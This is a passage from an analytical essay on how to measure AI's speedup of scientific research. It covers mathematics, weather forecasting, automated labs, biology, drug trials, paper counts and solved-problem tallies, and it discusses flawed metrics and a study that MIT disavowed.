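The attainable speedup also depends on what counts as progress. Suppose mathematicians spend 30% of their time understanding each other's results, and AI makes the rest of their work 20 times faster. If progress means theorems that people understand, the field then moves about 3 times faster, though someone who counted only proofs could report a speedup of 20.

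### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is mostly computation too, and forecasters have decades of detailed records. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on 39 years of these records. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute, and it beat the leading conventional system on 90% of the measures compared.

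Researchers can also test a new model without waiting for new weather, by keeping some past years out of the training data and comparing the model's forecasts with what happened in those years. This works less well for rare events. If a region has one extreme storm a decade, 39 years of records contain only about four.

Making a weather forecast in a minute is a task speedup, not a research speedup. A better measure of research progress is how far ahead forecasters can accurately predict the weather. In recent decades, this range has grown by roughly one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. If the range now grew by a day every two years, progress would be five times its historical rate.

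Chaos would eventually slow progress in weather forecasting, because small errors in the starting measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors doubled every two days, measuring today's weather twice as accurately would add two days to the forecast, and measuring it ten times as accurately would add fewer than seven. Amodei expects that even extremely powerful AI could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than people can now.

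### Automated materials laboratories

AI can propose new materials much faster than chemists can make them, so some laboratories have automated synthesis too. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described one of these, the A-Lab in California, in *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials*. Its robots mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays, while software chooses the recipes and changes the ones that fail. In 17 days, the lab attempted almost 60 compounds, and the team reported making most of them.

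Automation can raise output even if no step gets faster. A robot that works all 168 hours of the week does 4.2 times as much as a person who works 40 hours at the same speed. Adding furnaces would raise output further, though each sample would still need the same heating time.

The A-Lab's weak point was verifying what it had made. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined its results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. In their view, the automated analysis had misidentified most of the products, and chemists already knew the others. If experts have to re-examine every sample, the laboratory can find new materials only as fast as the experts can check them.

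### Laboratory biology

Biologists face slow experiments, high costs and poor data. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, McCarty argues that the speed of experiments is probably the biggest bottleneck. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a routine step, can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Biologists often can't even predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium, so they have to test it.

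This work is hard to automate. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project was failing because a chemical had leaked from a rubber gasket and interfered with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to detect an oily film without being instructed to look for one.

Biologists can still shorten some of the waiting by using organisms that grow faster. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, compared with 20 for *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* describes newer methods that join pieces of DNA in one step instead of several. Cost is harder to reduce. According to McCarty, the price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but it has not fallen since 2020.

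*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps people with laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to complete a series of tasks without human guidance. A randomly chosen half could use mid-2025 AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

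| Share of participants who completed | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| The core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture alone, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without, so that comparison is very imprecise. The difference in cell culture among all participants could also be due to chance. It is clearer among participants who attended regularly, but that comparison leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

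Completion rates can't be converted into a research speedup multiplier. Even if AI enables a quarter more beginners to grow cells, a biologist who already knows how may gain nothing. The models in the trial are also well over a year old.

### Drug development and the path of rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the drug's target protein and to design the molecule. The later dates below come from the company's plans, as reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

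| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Company identifies the target protein |
| About mid-2021 | Company chooses a molecule to develop |
| 2025 | Researchers publish results from a trial in 71 patients |
| September 2026 | First patient joins the Phase 3 trial, the large trial before approval |
| November 2028 | Last patient joins |
| December 2029 | First results |
| September 2030 | Approval, if all goes well |

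*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to get from the target to the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the traditional time for early discovery at 2.5 to 4 years, so AI made this stage roughly 1.7 to 2.7 times faster.

The company's chief executive told reporters that after discovery, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The whole path from target to approval would take about 10.75 years. With discovery at the traditional pace, it would have taken between 11.75 and 13.25 years. AI would therefore have brought the drug to patients only 1.1 to 1.2 times faster.

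This estimate relies on the company's own figure for traditional discovery, and it assumes that researchers without AI would have chosen the same target. If they would have missed that target, AI mainly contributed a treatment that might not otherwise exist, and the time saved matters less.

The treatment also has to work. In the 2025 trial, patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98.4 mL more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 mL less. The review *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* notes that researchers still have to confirm the benefit. About 58% of Phase 3 trials succeed, according to Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*.

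Faster discovery can also shift the backlog to later stages of development. By July 2026, Insilico Medicine had chosen 31 molecules to develop, but only one, rentosertib, was in Phase 3.

### What could shorten the trials

Rentosertib's final stage takes 48 months on the company's timetable. Recruiting 320 patients takes 26 months, treating the last patient takes 12, and analysis, paperwork and review take the remaining 10.

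More effective drugs could shorten recruitment. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so doubling the effect cuts the number to about a quarter. Recruiting 80 patients at the same rate would take 6.5 months, and the final stage would be 1.7 times faster. But a small trial can miss side effects. If a drug harms 1 patient in 100, the chance of seeing at least one case is 96% among 320 treated patients and 55% among 80.

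A better drug doesn't speed up a trial much when the outcome being measured is rare or slow to appear. Teslo gives the example of osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. An unusually good rat model helps researchers choose promising drugs, and almost 84% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed. Yet those trials need 10,000 to 16,000 people and last three to five years, because researchers must wait for enough fractures. They cost $500 million to $1 billion each, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development. By contrast, Covid vaccines worked very well and infections were common, and by Amodei's account regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months.

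Reducing failures could save more time than speeding up any single trial. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds. Suppose developing a treatment takes three attempts of 12 years each, and each attempt depends on lessons from the last, so the total is 36 years. If AI found a drug that succeeded on the first attempt, and that attempt took 8.4 years, the treatment would arrive 4.3 times sooner, even though the trials were no faster.

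Doctors can sometimes measure a *surrogate outcome*, an early sign that predicts the benefit patients care about. For osteoporosis, researchers can measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Getting regulators to accept this measure took 12 years, which Teslo blames on scattered data, poor funding and a slow approval process more than on the science. Accepted surrogates may also attract investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers, where regulators usually accept surrogates, received 112% more private research money than solid tumours, where regulators accept surrogates about half the time.

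Companies can also skip or combine stages. According to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*, Insilico Medicine planned to move to Phase 3 in China without the usual second part of Phase 2. This saves time, but the company starts its most expensive trial knowing less about the drug.

Researchers could also replace the placebo group with records from earlier patients. If half of rentosertib's 320 patients were on a placebo, this would save about 13 months of recruitment. But it would bring back the selection effect that randomized trials remove, because the earlier patients might have been sicker or had worse care.

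Running more trials in parallel can raise the number of new drugs per year, but it doesn't make any drug arrive sooner. With ten times as many good candidates, patients and trial sites, a company could eventually produce ten times as many drugs per year, each after the same 8.4 years. Progress would then be ten times faster if the drugs were independent, but extra trials would add little if each drug depended on the results of the previous one.

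### Amodei's argument for tenfold faster biology

Amodei thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. This forecast is for "powerful AI", which would be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work 10 to 100 times faster than people and run as millions of copies. It would also plan experiments and direct the people or robots who carry them out.

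Amodei claims that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He expects AI to make them at least ten times as often, partly because the same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to use it for editing genes. Successful projects often start on small budgets, and most don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue many at once.

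This evidence has other explanations. Researchers may succeed repeatedly because their first success brings them money, staff and equipment. CRISPR looks like a missed opportunity in hindsight, but we don't know how many equally promising ideas would have failed.

For biology as a whole to go ten times faster, the progress that doesn't come from new tools would also have to speed up. If new tools account for half of progress and arrive ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace, biology goes 5.5 times faster. Amodei gets to 10 by assuming that most other progress follows from the tools.

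Amodei doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, but is open to it fitting 1,000 years into five to ten. Over ten years, that is also a multiplier of 100, but the longer period allows for the time the first results take to arrive, however many copies of the AI are working. If the first results took two years and biology then went 125 times faster, there would be no extra progress in the first year but 1,000 years' worth by the end of the tenth.

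McCarty's main objection is that scientists need much better measurements of real cells before they can build a "virtual cell" that would let them run experiments on a computer. Existing methods mostly capture a few kinds of molecule at a single moment. Amodei answers that AI would invent better ways of measuring, as well as analyse the data. McCarty agrees that AI will speed up biology, so they disagree mainly about how much slow laboratory work has to come first.

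Amodei later said that trials of AI-designed drugs might take only a year. Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its length. Patients' bodies need time to respond even to an excellent drug. AI also needs data from human trials to learn which drugs will work in people, so slow trials would delay the design of better drugs too.

Amodei and Teslo mostly agree on regulation. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval process could handle them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says the process usually takes seven to eight years and asks regulators to prepare standards for replacing some animal tests and trial steps with AI predictions. Teslo would also let most early trials begin without the national regulator's prior approval, as in Australia, where industry leaders say such trials start about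 twice as fast as in the United States.

Researchers still disagree about how strong AI-designed drugs will be and how well AI can predict their effects before anyone takes them. One-year trials are plausible for a powerful drug against a disease that changes quickly, but much less plausible for osteoporosis or ageing unless regulators accept a reliable surrogate endpoint. AI could therefore speed up the discovery of new biological tools tenfold while speeding up progress in treating slow diseases much less.

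### Combining fields into one number

A single multiplier for science averages fields with very different speedups, so calculating it requires deciding how much weight to give each field. As an illustration, mathematics might go 10 times faster, laboratory biology 3 times and drug development 1.4 times.

| What determines the weights | Mathematics | Laboratory biology | Drug development | Multiplier for "science" |
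|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every field counts equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.8 |
| Number of researchers | 5% | 60% | 35% | 2.8 |
| Research spending | 2% | 38% | 60% | 2.2 |
| Direct benefit to patients | 0% | 20% | 80% | 1.7 |

The weights are invented, but weighting by spending will generally give more weight to fields with expensive experiments, which are often the ones that AI speeds up least. An equal-weight average also depends on where people draw the boundaries between fields. Splitting mathematics into algebra and geometry, each 10 times faster, would raise the average from 4.8 to 6.1 without any change in the research.

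When fields are weighted by their output, AI can change the weights. Suppose mathematics and drug development start with equal outputs. Their average speedup is 5.7 with the old weights. After the speedup, mathematics accounts for 88% of the combined output, so the new weights raise the average to 8.9.

An ordinary average of speedups is also wrong for a goal that needs several fields in turn. If a treatment takes five years of mathematical modelling followed by five years of drug development, the speedups of 10 and 1.4 reduce the total from 10 years to about 4.1. The overall speedup is about 2.5, less than half the ordinary average of 5.7.

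## Counting papers and discoveries as a measure of speedup

Mathematicians, biologists and drug developers all write papers, so counting papers seems like an easy way to compare the pace of their fields. Researchers have also counted solved problems, new materials and patents. The output gain is the count with AI divided by the count without it. This equals the research speedup multiplier only if the average paper or discovery is worth as much as before and nothing except AI has changed the count.

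### Papers by researchers who use AI

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science).

The researchers inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared how often each word appeared in the human and AI versions, and flagged later abstracts that resembled the AI versions. They treated an author as an AI user from that author's first flagged preprint onwards. AI users posted 36% more preprints on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors with no flagged preprints.

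The gains were 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the help was with writing in English.

This kind of detector misses people who heavily edit AI's text, and it goes out of date. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that use of the word "delve", a well-known sign of AI writing, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

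### A gain that appears without any effect

A more serious flaw is that the method of dating AI use produces an apparent gain even if AI has no effect, as Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*.

Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, with random variation, and a detector flags one paper in five at random. The month before the first flag can't contain flagged papers. Months with few papers are more likely to meet that condition, so the average for that month is only 0.8 papers. Output then returns to its usual average of 1, and the author seems to have become 25% more productive.

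Renault and colleagues repeated the arXiv analysis with flags unrelated to AI and found gains about as large as the original ones. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a reply with new estimates that avoid the problem. The table converts both groups' results to percentages.

| Calculation | Apparent gain in papers per author |
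|---|---|
| Original estimate for arXiv | 36% |
| Renault and colleagues' replication | 43% |
| Flagging abstracts with the word "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| Flagging papers at random | 35% |
| Using the AI detector on papers from before ChatGPT | 12% |
| New estimate: AI users' output in early 2024 compared with early 2022 | 17% to 25% |
| New estimate: new users compared with authors not yet flagged | 7% |

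Kusumegi and colleagues also argue that the false flags don't prove AI had no effect. If AI made authors more productive, even a random flag would tend to fall in the months when their output surged. This is a fair point, but it can't explain the 12% gain found before ChatGPT existed.

The new estimates are more credible than the original 36%, but they still don't measure AI's effect. The comparison of 2024 with 2022 includes anything else that changed authors' output over those two years. The 7% probably understates the difference between users and non-users, because some of the comparison authors later used AI themselves. But, as in the studies of coding agents, people chose when to start using AI, and those with several finished experiments to write up may have had more reason to start. Kusumegi and colleagues make no causal claim. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites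 another study that found gains of 15% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, but that study also inferred AI use from text.

Even a true gain of 25% wouldn't necessarily mean faster research. If writing takes up a fifth of a project, AI that did all the writing instantly would raise output by 25%, but the experiments would take just as long. Papers per author can also rise because teams get larger. Suppose three researchers each write one paper a year alone. If they instead put all three names on every paper, each has three papers a year, but the field still has only three in total.

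### Weaker signals of quality and narrower topics

Polished writing used to be a rough sign of good research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that preprints with more complex language were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Reviewers can no longer rely on good prose to pick out the better AI-assisted papers, though these papers aren't necessarily worse on average than others.

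More papers also add less if they all cover the same ground. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI had consistent career advantages, but their work clustered in the areas with the most data and led to less follow-on research. The study covers several generations of AI, not just chatbots. Selection may explain some of the career advantages, since scientists with good data and well-funded laboratories are better placed to use AI and would probably have done well without it.

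Bekkerman and colleagues tested whether whole fields were narrowing by measuring the overlap in vocabulary between pairs of papers. Across 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, the variety of topics hardly changed in mathematics and physics. It fell in computer science, but the fall began long before ChatGPT. Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, mostly because journals had added standard statements, such as those on licensing and authors' roles. Removing 105 of these stock phrases eliminated much of the apparent decline in variety.

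The two studies don't contradict each other, because AI-assisted papers can cluster together without noticeably narrowing a whole field. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that authors who adopted AI cited newer and slightly less-cited work. The evidence that AI narrows science is therefore mixed.

### arXiv's doubled volume

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. If submissions had kept growing at the earlier rate of 9.6% a year, there would have been about 24,700 in September 2026. The actual number was 1.63 times as high.

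A comparison with a historical rate also includes growth from causes other than the use of AI, such as interest in AI as a subject. Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years.

The average paper may also be worth less. Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media that arXiv had complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors splitting one study into several papers. If the average submission is now worth 61% of what it would have been without the surge, the extra papers add nothing to the total value.

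In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month as a stopgap. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that co-authors can take turns submitting, because the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper. Avasthi objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on moderators' time rather than on how much science people do. If the cap starts to hold submissions down, arXiv's totals will become an even poorer measure of research.

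### Solved problems in mathematics

A famous open problem is harder to split into several small results than a study is to split into several papers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is a rate of 64 a year, 16 times the earlier record of 4 in a year.

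The ratio depends on the baseline. The record year was unusually good, and 1992 to 2025 as a whole produced fewer than 32 solutions, or less than one a year. The recent pace is more than 68 times that average. But the last six months may also be unusual, and the pace can't continue for long on this list because, at 64 solutions a year, the remaining 68 problems would run out in about 13 months.

AI did not reach this total mainly by finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

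The count doesn't account for shifts in effort. AI companies have aimed their models at famous problems. A mathematician who leaves an obscure question to work on a famous one also adds to the count, but nobody records the lost progress on the obscure question.

A list of successes also gives little indication of how many attempts failed. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined OpenAI's October release of 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of those it tried, and solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. It later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Output measured in papers is almost twice output measured in problems, and more than three times output measured in full solutions.

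The most-discussed problems aren't typical of mathematics either, since much research develops new theories or answers little-known questions. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by importance, using ratings from language models. OpenAI's release alone included proofs for 90 of the 500 (18%).

Dates can also mislead, because a solution may be recorded years after it was found. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on a public website between January 2024 and August 2025. People had solved some of them years earlier, and the status of those problems changed only because someone had found or checked the old solution.

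The most basic objection is that solving a problem isn't the same as understanding it. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said solutions are only a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in OpenAI's papers once they understood them, but adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI.

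If mathematicians could absorb only eight major proofs a year, twice the old record for producing them, the multiplier for understood results would be 2 rather than 16.

### The materials study that MIT disavowed

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that seemed to measure discoveries directly. It described an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. The paper reported that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study*. The Wall Street Journal's *MIT Says It No Longer Stands Behind Student’s AI Research Paper* reports that two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had championed the paper.

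MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025 after a confidential review, saying it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT also said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. The three percentages are not reliable enough to use, even as a rough guide or as one entry in an average.

The results were plausible. The gain shrank between discovery and finished product, much as Demirer and colleagues later found for software. But other people still need to be able to check the data. Renault and colleagues could rebuild the preprint study's analysis and find its flaw because arXiv's records are public. When a company's records have to stay private, the company could at least confirm that it supplied them, and an independent researcher could check a sample. Patents are easier to check because anyone who knows the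 company's name can look up its filings.

### Adjusting counts for quality

To measure the value of papers, experts could rate random samples from different years without knowing the dates or whether the authors had used AI. Polished writing is no longer a reliable sign of quality, so an editor would first have to rewrite the samples in the same plain style. The gain in total value would be the change in the number of papers multiplied by the change in their average rating. If arXiv's volume is 1.63 times the old trend and the average paper is worth 70% as much as before, the gain is a factor of 1.14. This would work for ordinary papers, but a sample of a few hundred could easily miss the rare breakthroughs that matter most.

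Counting only papers that pass peer review is easier, but a conference with 2,000 places accepts 2,000 papers no matter how much research speeds up. Counting citations doesn't solve the problem either, because Bekkerman and colleagues found that the average paper lists more and more references. If the number of papers doubles and each one has 20% more references, total citations rise by a factor of 2.4 even if no paper is more useful. Dividing by the total number of citations removes this inflation but also hides any real growth. Citations can therefore help compare papers from the same year, but not the pace of research in different years.

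Solved problems are the easiest to adjust, because researchers can fix the list and the weights in advance. In *TCS500 benchmark*, Koucký and Rozhoň list problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026, record the earliest public date of each solution, and estimate the probability that a solution exists. Adding up the probabilities avoids having to classify each doubtful case as solved or unsolved. For example, ten problems at 95% and ten at 50% count as 14.5 solutions. Calculating a multiplier would also require a list of problems that were open in, say, January 2016, and a count of the problems on it that people solved each year.

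Such a count also needs a rule for partial results. ProofAtlas classifies 243 of its 500 problems as open with some subcases solved, so giving each half credit would add more than 120 solutions to the total. The weights should reflect each problem's importance as judged before anyone solved it, because people may call a problem easy once AI has found the answer.

New materials should count only after another laboratory has made them and confirmed that they are new. The A-Lab's disputed results show how much this rule could lower a total. In mathematics, the closest equivalent would be to count a solution once other mathematicians have used its ideas to prove something else. That would come closer to measuring understanding, but it could take years. If AI also wrote the later proofs, someone would still have to check whether any person had understood the original solution.
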